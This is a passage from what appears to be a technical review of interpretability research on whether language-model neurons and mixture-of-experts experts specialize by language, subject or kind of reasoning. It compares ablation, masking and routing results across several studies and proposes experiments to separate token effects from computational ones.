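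The size of the damage also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing the neurons' activity with activity from the alternative version pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while replacing it with an average or zero only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the one model on which Han and colleagues compared the methods, averages and zeros lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 8.5 points within a domain and by at most 1.3 points across domains. The division between domains therefore doesn't depend on the method, but the model keeps most of its accuracy without these neurons.

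The division is also clearest among the most influential neurons. With the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Ablating that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found less separation when they counted shared connections, since their circuits had to recover most of a model's performance.

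The double dissociation mentioned at the start, between grammatical errors and faulty physical reasoning, also came from ablating the top 5 per cent. It is based on one model's answers to one question about a rubber band, so the averages over many tasks are much better evidence.

### Could the prompts explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which alone could produce overlapping neurons. To check this, Han and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a much smaller and older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions right in 77 per cent of the language pairs but only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs. It did worse than guessing on the reasoning pairs because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions.

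Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Leaving out the language tasks reduced GPT-2's ratio to 1.6, which was borderline significant. The three reasoning domains separated clearly only in models that could do the tasks. This is good evidence that the prompts alone don't create the pattern, but weaker evidence about which features of the prompts the capable models were using.

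Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. They measured how well each grouping matched the four domains, using an index that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect match. The groups based on neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for groups based on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and at most 0.36 for groups based on the three other measures of similarity. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap in neurons after the researchers controlled for each measure. The effect was smallest when they controlled for sentence embeddings, which suggests that similar meaning explains part of the overlap.

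Prompt format may explain another part. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template, with two solved examples before the question. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that multiple-choice and free-answer versions of the same kind of content shared 35 per cent of their most important neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 per cent.

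The controls also compared prompts but not answers. Arithmetic problems usually have numbers as answers, while most of the language tasks require a choice between forms of a word. As with the two identical sums in Csordás and colleagues' networks, some of the separation may come from the answers rather than the reasoning. But the formal tasks also included logic, code and sums in words, so a single type of answer can't explain the whole domain.

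### The interference explanation

Han and colleagues argue that models develop separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning because this prevents interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to draw on deduction, knowledge of people's motives and knowledge of how bullets travel, all while parsing the sentence. If these tasks shared neurons, they could interfere with each other both during use and during learning. The researchers suggest that the pressure to avoid this interference may be enough to produce specialization, even though models don't need to save energy as brains do.

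The finding shows that specialization doesn't require a biological energy constraint, since these models specialize without one. It doesn't rule out other pressures to limit activity, because training can make activity sparse without an explicit penalty.

The claim that avoiding interference is sufficient for specialization has much weaker support. Han and colleagues compared models that were already trained and did not vary any possible cause of specialization. All six models learned from mixed text, and none had a counterpart trained with less interference. Comparing GPT-2 with the other models doesn't test the claim either, because it differs from them in size, training data and ability.

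If interference during use causes separation, the skills that a model most often needs at the same time as another should separate most. Language is the skill most often needed in this way, and it did have the lowest overlap with other domains. But the language tasks also differ from the others in their prompts and answers, which could produce the same result. An explanation based on interference also has to explain why Armstrong and colleagues found no dedicated neurons for school subjects.

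A stronger test would measure interference directly, by checking whether pairs of tasks whose gradients conflict early in training end up sharing fewer neurons than pairs whose gradients agree. Researchers could also train the same model on data mixtures in which two skills conflict more or less often. Both tests require measurements during training.

### The first steps of training

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, applied attribution patching at every step of early training. They trained a 410-million-parameter model from random weights in two runs at different numerical precisions. Their longest record covers 165 steps, or about 350 million tokens. That is less than one token per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Of their 14 tasks, eight tested language, four physical reasoning and two social reasoning.

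Before any training, two of the language tasks shared 15.3 per cent of their top neurons, compared with about 1 per cent expected from random selection. Li and Li conclude that the division of neurons exists before learning, so it can't have arisen to avoid interference.

But these two tasks are nearly the same. Both require a noun to agree with a word such as "that" or "those", and they differ only in whether the noun's plural is regular, like "boys", or irregular, like "axes". A neuron with random weights that happens to respond differently to "that" and "those" can get a high attribution in both tasks. The interference explanation also predicts that tasks with the same rule will share neurons, so this overlap is not evidence against it.

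A third agreement task, which put an adjective before the noun, supports this simpler reading. Its prompts used phrases such as "this bad dish" and "these bad dishes", so both versions ended with the same word, and every neuron in the first layer had an attribution of exactly zero. This is expected in Pythia, the model design that Li and Li used, because its first feed-forward block takes only the current token as input. Li and Li leave the cause open, partly because inserting a random word before the noun did not have the same effect. That result could still fit this explanation if the inserted word differed between the two versions. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) describes a similar effect in another untrained model, where the neurons that best identified concepts were mostly in the first layer, probably because related texts share words.

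Overlap before training is therefore a reason to be cautious about the measure, much like the face-selective units that Baek and colleagues found in untrained vision networks. The answer word can also affect the measure. When Li and Li changed it in artificial sentences, about 85 per cent of a task's top neurons changed.

During training, the overlap between the two agreement tasks rose above 50 per cent in one run, with large jumps at steps 19 and 80. The other run had jumps at similar points. The physical tasks, which the model did not learn, overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks from other domains. Likewise, in the GPT-2 comparison, clear grouping appeared only in the domain that the model had learned.

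Li and Li's gradient measurements are more direct evidence about interference. In one run, as the group of shared neurons grew, the agreement between the tasks' gradients in those neurons fell below the level in random neurons. It recovered after the group shrank. One might expect this if training removes neurons that receive conflicting gradients from the shared group. In the other run, the agreement fell much less and was never significantly below the random level.

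The shared neurons also received at least twice as much gradient as the neurons for the adjective task, yet the updates to both groups were about equal in size. This fits the suggestion that AdamW reduces the advantage that shared paths have in the neural race model.

These runs can't show whether interference divides the two domains, because interference can only matter once a model is learning both, and this model made real progress only on language. The evidence also comes from two short runs of one small model, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Li and Li are not certain that precision was the only difference between the runs.

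### Checkpoints from longer training

Measurements from later in training would be more informative. Li and Li mention that physical tasks form a group in checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter model but not of a 1.4-billion-parameter one. They describe this evidence as secondhand and have not yet run their own test at the larger size.

Zhou and colleagues tracked mixture-of-experts models through pretraining and later stages. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the residual stream on different kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. In OLMoE, after 20 billion tokens, two samples of the same kind of text already shared 70.5 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 20.8 per cent for samples of different kinds. This gap stayed roughly constant for the rest of training, although many of the neurons responsible for it changed.

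The neurons' ranking changed much less during later training than during pretraining. Median correlations between rankings at neighbouring checkpoints were 0.84 to 0.94 during pretraining and above 0.99 afterwards. If the same holds for the models Han and colleagues studied, the division of neurons in those models probably comes from pretraining rather than from learning to follow instructions.

However, the gap could have formed at any point in the first 20 billion tokens, which is nearly 60 times as many tokens as in Li and Li's longest run. The rankings also reflect how strongly neurons contribute to the residual stream, not how much they affect an answer. Mathematical and medical texts use different words, and this alone could activate different neurons.

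*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks features, which can involve many neurons, across checkpoints of language models. After 1 to 4 billion tokens of training, the features most important for grammar mainly detected simple patterns such as suffixes and irregular plurals. After 286 billion tokens, more of them detected grammatical and semantic categories. Li and Li's measurements ended before the earliest of these checkpoints, so the overlap they found may reflect sensitivity to particular words more than to general rules of grammar.

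## Neurons for languages and code but not for school subjects

In August 2026, Han and colleagues reported separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning. The same month, Armstrong and colleagues reported neurons that serve a single language or code, but found none that serve a single school subject. They argue that separate neurons form only where kinds of text use different tokens.

### Shares and masks

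The three models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 feed-forward neurons. Armstrong and colleagues made two comparisons of four domains each. The first used English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The second used English-language exam questions on quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

Between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons were strongly selective for a language or for code, but none were for a school subject. A neuron counts as strongly selective if its share of activity for one domain is above 0.60, which means it is more than 4.5 times as active on that domain as on the average of the other three. For school subjects, 99 per cent of neurons were less than twice as active on any subject as on the average of the others, though a probe could still usually identify the subject.

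To test whether the models needed the selective neurons, the researchers masked (set to zero) the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares for each domain. They measured the increase in prediction error and subtracted the increase from masking the same number of random neurons. The table gives the average results for languages and code. An increase of one nat means that the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

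| Model | Neurons above 0.60 (%) | Damage to masked domain (nats) | Damage to other domains (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14 | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 3.37 | 0.006 |

Masking a domain's neurons did almost all of its damage in that domain. This is partly due to how the neurons were chosen, since a neuron with a high share for Chinese is much less active on English, and masking it changes little there. The large damage within the masked domain is stronger evidence, because a highly active neuron isn't necessarily important to the model's performance.

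The four masks had almost no neurons in common, so together they covered about 8 per cent of each model, but at most a seventh of those neurons had a share above the 0.60 threshold. The lack of overlap is also weak evidence of specialization. A neuron's shares add up to 1, so it can't have a high share for two domains, and the masks for school subjects hardly overlapped either.

The paper gives two different figures for how much of the maximum damage results from masking 2 per cent of neurons. The list of contributions gives about 94 per cent across all four domains and all three models, while the results section gives an average of 72 per cent. The higher figure is close to the result for Chinese in Mistral-7B, where masking 2 per cent of neurons did 91.6 per cent as much damage as masking 20 per cent. The lower figure is safer because it appears with the detailed results.

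Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that larger models depend more on their language neurons. But the three models come from different families, so they differ in vocabulary and training data as well as size. Much of the increase also comes from one result. Masking the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B raised its error on Chinese by 8.58 nats, while masking the neurons for each of its other three domains raised the error on that domain by an average of only 1.63 nats.

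### Damage to school subjects

Masking the top neurons for a school subject lowered accuracy more on that subject (12.1 to 18.1 percentage points) than on the others (3.1 to 7.6 points), after subtracting the effect of random masks, although the paper describes the damage as flat. The paper also reports that the loss on the target subject was at most 2.4 times the loss on the others in every model. This is inconsistent with these ranges, because the model that lost 3.1 points on the other subjects lost at least 12.1 on the target subject, or at least 3.9 times as much.

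Masking the neurons for elementary science harmed all four subjects, probably because those questions depend on ordinary English and common sense. The paper describes only one pool of questions. If the researchers used the same questions to choose the neurons and test the masks, that could have inflated the damage to the masked subject. The paper therefore gives good evidence that no neuron responds almost exclusively to one school subject, but it doesn't show that every mask harms all subjects equally.

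### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the language and code masks on 150 mathematical word problems written in English. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Neurons masked | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
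| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Masking the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than masking random ones. For Qwen the difference was 17.3 points, but its accuracy fell only 12 points compared with the unmasked model, because the random mask happened to raise accuracy. The higher baseline makes the loss look larger, though the paper calls the Qwen result conservative. With 150 problems, an accuracy of 30 per cent has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

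Code neurons may matter for mathematics because code and mathematics both require step-by-step formal operations. A simpler explanation is that some of these neurons respond to numbers and symbols. None of the four domains was mathematics, so a neuron that responds to digits and equals signs would probably have had its highest share for code.

The Chinese mask lowered Llama's score by 10 points but had little effect on the other two models. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the amount of Chinese mathematics in each model's pretraining data, which they only presumed. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was probably trained on more Chinese mathematics than Llama, yet it lost only 1.3 points.

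### Earlier work on language neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, selected neurons by how often they are active in each language. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a neuron is active on text in language $k$, rescaled so that the probabilities for all languages add up to 1. The neuron's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

With seven languages, $H$ is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ for a neuron equally active in all of them and 0 for a neuron active in only one. A neuron equally active in two languages and silent in the rest has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method can therefore count a shared neuron as specific to each of its languages.

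Tang and colleagues masked the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, one language at a time. In LLaMA-2 and several other models, this mainly raised the prediction error in the masked language. When they used average activity instead of the probability of being active, masking did more harm to other languages; masking Indonesian neurons, for example, also harmed Spanish. Armstrong and colleagues used average activity too, so their cleaner results may be partly due to their choice of four very different domains.

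Related languages were less separate. Tang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 questions in several languages and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. French answers scored 4.22 with random neurons masked, 2.50 with French neurons masked and 2.57 with Spanish neurons masked, so masking Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as masking French neurons. Chinese and Japanese also shared about a quarter of their neurons, which the researchers attribute to the languages' common characters.

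In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) object that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it. They applied the entropy method to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and tested it with multiple-choice exams in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Masking the selected neurons hardly changed accuracy, and masking random neurons usually reduced it more.

Their own method, CRANE, works backwards from a model's output to estimate how much each neuron contributed. It then selects neurons whose contributions have more extreme values in one language than in the others. Masking the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese, but also by 10.6 points in English. Masking the English set lowered it by 11.0 points in English and 9.1 in Vietnamese. Masking the Chinese set hurt performance in Chinese less than masking random neurons. CRANE therefore found neurons that the model needed,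 but it needed most of them in more than one language, so Le and Li describe them as selective but not exclusive.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. A model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, so it could lose the ability to write Chinese and still choose correctly. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well models predict running text, which would reveal that loss. But Le and Li also found that the entropy method's neurons had little effect on written answers, whereas Tang and colleagues had found a large effect in a model ten times the size. The results of Armstrong and colleagues answer the objection for predicting text in a language, but not for understanding it.

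### The role of distinct tokens

Armstrong and colleagues propose that separate neurons form "where and only where" the training data already divide at the level of tokens. Chinese text would then mostly change weights that English doesn't use, while biology and physics texts would change much the same weights because they share most of their words. They did not measure these changes or train models on different data mixtures.

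The two comparisons differ in more than tokens. Languages also differ in grammar, and the researchers tested languages with running text but school subjects with exam questions.

The position of the neurons fits the token explanation. Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the last layers, where a model computes its prediction of the next token. Tang and colleagues found language neurons mainly in the first and last layers, where models process input tokens and produce output tokens.

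Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the role of tokens more directly in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They converted text in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into the Latin alphabet, which changes the tokens but keeps the words and their order. They then used the entropy method to select neurons for each version. The neurons for the converted text typically overlapped by less than 30 per cent with those for the original script, and hardly at all with those for English. Shuffling the words of a sentence, which largely keeps the tokens, had much less effect on which neurons the method selected.

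This is good evidence that neurons selected for a language depend heavily on its written form. But the neurons that mattered most when the models generated text were those that stayed the same when the written form changed. The models can therefore have many script-specific neurons and still rely on shared ones. The experiment also changed only the input to models that were already trained. Hindi in Latin letters may have been a separate kind of text in their pretraining data, with its own typical sources and subjects.

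Distinct tokens may be enough to produce separate neurons, but the results of Han and colleagues suggest they aren't necessary. Their tasks were all in English, apart from some code and symbolic formulas. When they grouped the tasks by the average embedding of their input tokens, the groups matched the four domains barely better than chance, scoring 0.04 out of 1. Groups based on shared vocabulary scored 0.12, while groups based on neurons scored 0.78.

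### Why the two studies differ

The two August studies used different models, methods and domains.

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Domains | languages and code, or school subjects | kinds of reasoning |
| Basis for choosing neurons | average activity over a text | estimated effect on one answer |
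| Neurons removed | 2 per cent | usually 0.1 per cent |
| Replacement activity | zero | activity from a problem with another answer |

Choosing neurons by their share of activity can give very different results from choosing them by attribution patching. Suppose a neuron's activity averages 1 on all four school subjects, but in arithmetic it is 2 for some problems and 0 for others, and this difference affects the answer. Its share for each subject is 0.25, so Armstrong and colleagues would not select it, but attribution patching could rank it highly for arithmetic. A neuron that is equally active throughout all Chinese text would have a high share for Chinese, but its attribution would be zero for a pair of Chinese problems because its activity is the same in both.

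A school subject also involves more than one kind of reasoning. Questions in biomedicine and history may both require recalling facts, while the quantitative group combined algebra, physics and logic. A model could therefore have separate neurons for recall and for formal reasoning without having them for each subject.

The two studies' ablation results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. When Han and colleagues removed the top 1 per cent of neurons for a task in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 29.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and 6.2 points on tasks in other domains. The ratio of these losses fell from 4.7 to 2.6 when they removed the top 5 per cent. For school subjects, Armstrong and colleagues removed 2 per cent of neurons and found losses of 12.1 to 18.1 points on the targeted subject and 3.1 to 7.6 points on the others. The interventions differ too much to compare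 precisely, but both studies found partial separation when they removed this many neurons.

Model size could also explain some of the difference. Han and colleagues found clear groups for the reasoning domains only in models that could do the tasks. The models of Armstrong and colleagues solved only 31 to 41 per cent of the mathematical word problems, so they may have been too weak to develop the same division.

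In all of the studies, code and mathematics share neurons. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code tasks shared more neurons with each other than with physical or social tasks. Their arithmetic tasks included sums written in words, so shared digits and symbols are unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result without choosing domains in advance. Their algorithm matched groups of neurons in three Qwen2.5 models with groups of texts from a varied set, maximizing each neuron group's average activity on its own texts while keeping the groups similar in size. The groups included ones for programming, mathematics and writing, and those for programming, mathematics and science had similar patterns of activity.

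These groups are weaker evidence of separation, because the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group even if the neuron serves several functions. It also rescales each neuron's activity by how much that activity varies, so a small but consistent preference can determine the neuron's group. Yu and colleagues predicted a text's category from the groups' average activities with about 82 per cent accuracy, but this is a form of probing and doesn't show that the groups have separate functions.

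### An experiment that could decide

A useful first step would be to apply both methods to the same domains in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method and how much from model size, but it would not explain why separate neurons form.

To find the cause, researchers would have to vary tokens and computations independently during pretraining. They could train copies of one model on the same texts but, in some copies, give biology its own tokens, so that "cell" in a biology text and "cell" in a history text become different tokens while the content and required reasoning stay the same. They could also add two sets of problems that use the same words in the same proportions but require different computations. Separate neurons for biology only when it has its own tokens would suggest that tokens cause the specialization,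 while separate neurons for the two problem sets would suggest that computations do.

| Texts compared | Tokens | Computations | If tokens decide | If computations decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and history, normal vocabulary | mostly shared | similar | shared neurons | shared neurons |
| Biology and history, separate vocabularies | different | similar | separate neurons | shared neurons |
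| Two sets of problems in the same words | shared | different | shared neurons | separate neurons |

The middle layers would be the most informative. Neurons near the input and output would probably separate whenever the vocabularies differ, because they handle different tokens. Neurons in the middle layers might separate too, since Csordás and colleagues' networks learned separate weights for two identical addition tasks with separate inputs and outputs. If the second and third comparisons both produced separate neurons in the middle layers, distinct tokens and different computations would each be enough to cause separation.

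## Language models pretrained under added constraints

Researchers have also changed one condition of training and compared the result with a control model, which is closer to a causal test than studying finished models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of a model's connections. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, restricted each document to some of the experts in a mixture of experts. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, started from already pretrained models and assigned parts of them to domains chosen in advance.

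| Experiment | Condition changed | Control | Main measure of specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse connections | Share of weights that can differ from zero | Dense model with similar prediction error | Size of the smallest circuit for a task |
| Document pools | Whether a document's tokens share a pool of experts | Same architecture and data, without pools | Accuracy on a subject with few experts kept |
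| Assigned domains | Whether labelled examples give each expert a domain | Same architecture without assigned domains, and an undivided model | Damage from removing one expert |

### Removing most connections

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every optimizer step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights still received gradients, so a later update could make one large enough to be kept.

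At that density, a neuron in a model with Llama3.1-8B's 4,096-entry residual stream would read only about four of the entries. This limit favors representing each concept with few neurons and stream entries. The training also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network, which is a much milder limit.

To look for circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they found which nodes they could freeze at their average activity without raising the error above a fixed target. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. The remaining nodes form the circuit, and the nonzero weights between them are its edges.

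The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining error. They were sufficient for the tasks, since freezing everything else preserved performance, and necessary, since removing them severely harmed it.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron near the input detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

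Sparse training may concentrate computations that dense models also perform. The sparse model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that it would fail on very long lists, which dilute the average. Both the sparse model and similarly capable dense models failed in this way.

### Are smaller circuits more separate?

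Circuits in a sparse model can be smaller than the corresponding circuits in a dense model but less separate. Suppose two circuits in the dense model have 160 nodes each and share 16. Removing one circuit then removes a tenth of the other. If the corresponding circuits in the sparse model have 10 nodes each and share 5, removing one removes half of the other.

Smaller circuits overlap less by chance. If two circuits each consist of $m$ nodes chosen at random from $N$, removing one also removes, on average, a fraction $m/N$ of the other's nodes. But circuits for tasks that need the same computation could share most of their nodes.

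The main results don't measure this overlap, because they test each circuit only on its own task. Connection counts provide some indirect evidence. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket-counting circuit has 4 edges in simplified form, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Some of the extra connections may do little, and others may serve different tasks.

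Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits for more complex tasks often include nodes that also serve other functions, although much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. It adds that, in general, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an interpretable weight is not necessarily specific to one task.

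A better test would be to remove each of the 20 circuits in turn and measure how much performance drops on each of the 20 tasks. Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models and circuits, so other researchers could run this test. So far, there is strong evidence that the circuits are compact but only suggestive evidence that they are separate from one another.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because many neurons stop working during training. Making a model sparser without enlarging it also worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves its predictions and makes its circuits more compact, but it has been difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

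The control matches the sparse model in prediction error, but not in width or amount of computation. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the sparse training method as a whole produces compact circuits, but it doesn't show that ordinary models would divide their work by task if they merely had fewer connections. In Béna and Goodman's small networks, specialization also required extreme sparsity, but only in the connections between two existing modules.

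### What standard mixtures of experts specialize in

A mixture of experts is already divided into separate sub-networks. For a token with internal state $x_t$, the router gives each expert $i$ a probability $p_t(i)$. If $K_t$ is the set of $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, the layer's output is

$$\sum_{i \in K_t} p_t(i)\,E_i(x_t),$$

where $E_i$ is the feed-forward network of expert $i$. Some designs add a shared expert that is active for every token.

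Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that experts often specialize in surface patterns, such as particular tokens, prepositions or punctuation, rather than in subjects such as medicine or law. Other work they cite found specialization in only a tiny subset of experts, or attributed it to the geometry of the model's representations.

Their own control model showed a similar pattern. They sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by how the model routed them. The clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. These kinds of word appear in texts on every subject, so each document's tokens were spread across many clusters.

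This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' proposal that differences between tokens determine which neurons become separate. However, neurons inside experts can still specialize by subject. In OLMoE, a standard mixture of experts, Zhou and colleagues found that the top neurons were largely different for different kinds of text.

### One pool of experts per document

EMO changes the routing during training so that all tokens in a document choose from the same pool of experts. The router first averages its probabilities over the document's $T$ tokens. The pool $D$ consists of the $d$ experts with the highest averages,

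$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i).$$

Each token then chooses its $k$ experts from the pool, using the rescaled probabilities

$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_t(j)}.$$

In an invented example, a layer with five experts processes the four-token document "The enzyme cuts DNA", using a pool of three experts and two active experts per token. The table lists the router's probabilities and the experts each token uses.

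| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Standard routing | With the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| enzyme | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| cuts | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| DNA | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 3 |
| Average | 0.138 | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.163 | 0.150 | | |

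Under standard routing, these four tokens use all five experts. Experts 2, 3 and 4 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. "The" can no longer use expert 1, its first choice. Its probabilities for the experts in the pool are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, so it uses experts 3 and 2. "DNA" must use expert 3 instead of expert 5.

"The" might have to use entirely different experts in a document about football than in one about another subject. An expert that handles only grammatical articles is therefore much less useful than under standard routing, and each pool of experts has to learn to process common words. EMO also has one shared expert, which can do some of this processing.

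The average covers the whole document, including text after the current token, so during training the choice of pool can reflect the document's subject from the first word. This makes the choice somewhat like the rule cue in the multitask recurrent networks.

The pool rule alone would let every document use the same experts. As in most mixtures of experts, a second training term encourages equal use of all experts. If training applies this term to only a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens towards many experts, which conflicts with the pool rule. Wang and colleagues instead applied the term across a much larger set of documents, so that different documents could use different pools. Rossigneux and Haroun's entropy terms balanced the use of modules in a similar way.

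The researchers also chose a new pool size at random for each document. In shorter runs, models trained only with pools of 32 experts did well with subsets of about that size but worse with much smaller subsets or with all their experts.

### Keeping only a few experts

EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each of its mixture layers has 128 experts, with eight active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens in which the learning rate fell steadily. The control had the same architecture and training data but used standard routing. The table lists the two models' scores with all experts available.

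| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average of five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored slightly lower than the standard mixture on everything except MMLU, although Wang and colleagues describe it as matching. The same was true when they trained both models on only 130 billion tokens, so the pool rule probably lowers scores slightly.

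To measure specialization, they used about 100 to 1,400 questions from each subject to find the experts that the router ranked highest. They then deleted the other experts and tested the model on new questions from the same subject. They also tried introducing the pool rule only in the final 50 billion tokens of training, less than 5 per cent of the total. The table lists percentage accuracy on MMLU without further training.

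| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pool rule only in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

EMO lost 1.4 points with a quarter of its experts and 2.9 points with an eighth. Across MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the standard mixture lost about 10 and 15 points. MMLU questions have four options, so a 15-point loss there would leave the standard mixture scoring close to chance. Introducing the pool rule late produced part of the effect, which suggests that experts can reorganize by subject even after long ordinary training.

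The choice of experts mattered, since randomly chosen subsets of EMO's experts quickly fell to the level of guessing as the subsets shrank. The standard mixture still performed poorly with few experts even when a more elaborate method chose them, so the difference between it and EMO doesn't seem to come from poor selection.

This test shows that a small group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but it doesn't directly show that the group is used only for that subject. A double dissociation between two subjects, such as biology and history, would be stronger evidence.

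EMO's routing is further evidence that the groups differ. Its clusters corresponded to subjects and kinds of writing, such as health, US politics and film reviews. The training rule partly explains this, because it makes tokens from the same document use similar experts. But the rule doesn't require two documents about health to use the same pool, and EMO learned to group them without subject labels.

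Wang and colleagues also compared average expert use across the 24 topics that Wettig and colleagues defined for web pages. In the standard mixture, most pairs of topics had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means an identical pattern. In EMO, the similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. Early layers distinguished topics less clearly in both models, as in the face-and-object networks.

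Because the two models had the same data and architecture, the control indicates that web text contains enough structure for experts to divide by subject, and that the standard mixture had enough experts to do so. Its training apparently didn't favor using the same experts throughout a document. The usual objective rewards correct predictions, and dividing experts by subject didn't improve predictions overall.

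The result also suggests that distinct tokens aren't necessary for subject specialization when routing favours it. It doesn't explain why Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons dedicated to school subjects, because they studied dense models, which have no router. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of limiting the number of experts from the effect of choosing them for the whole document. A control that gave each document a random pool of experts could help distinguish the two.

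### Assigning domains to experts

AlKhamissi and colleagues taught a model which parts should handle which domains. They began with five pretrained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every transformer block, including its attention, and added a router that sends each token to one copy in each layer. The four copies were to handle language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Training then had three stages:

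1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 worked problems. GPT-4o had labelled each part of the answers with one of the four domains, and the label determined which expert processed those tokens.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same problems.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 examples of following instructions, without domain labels.

After this training, removing the logic expert greatly reduced performance on mathematical problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert reduced performance on most tasks. Some groups of exam subjects depended mainly on one expert, while others used several.

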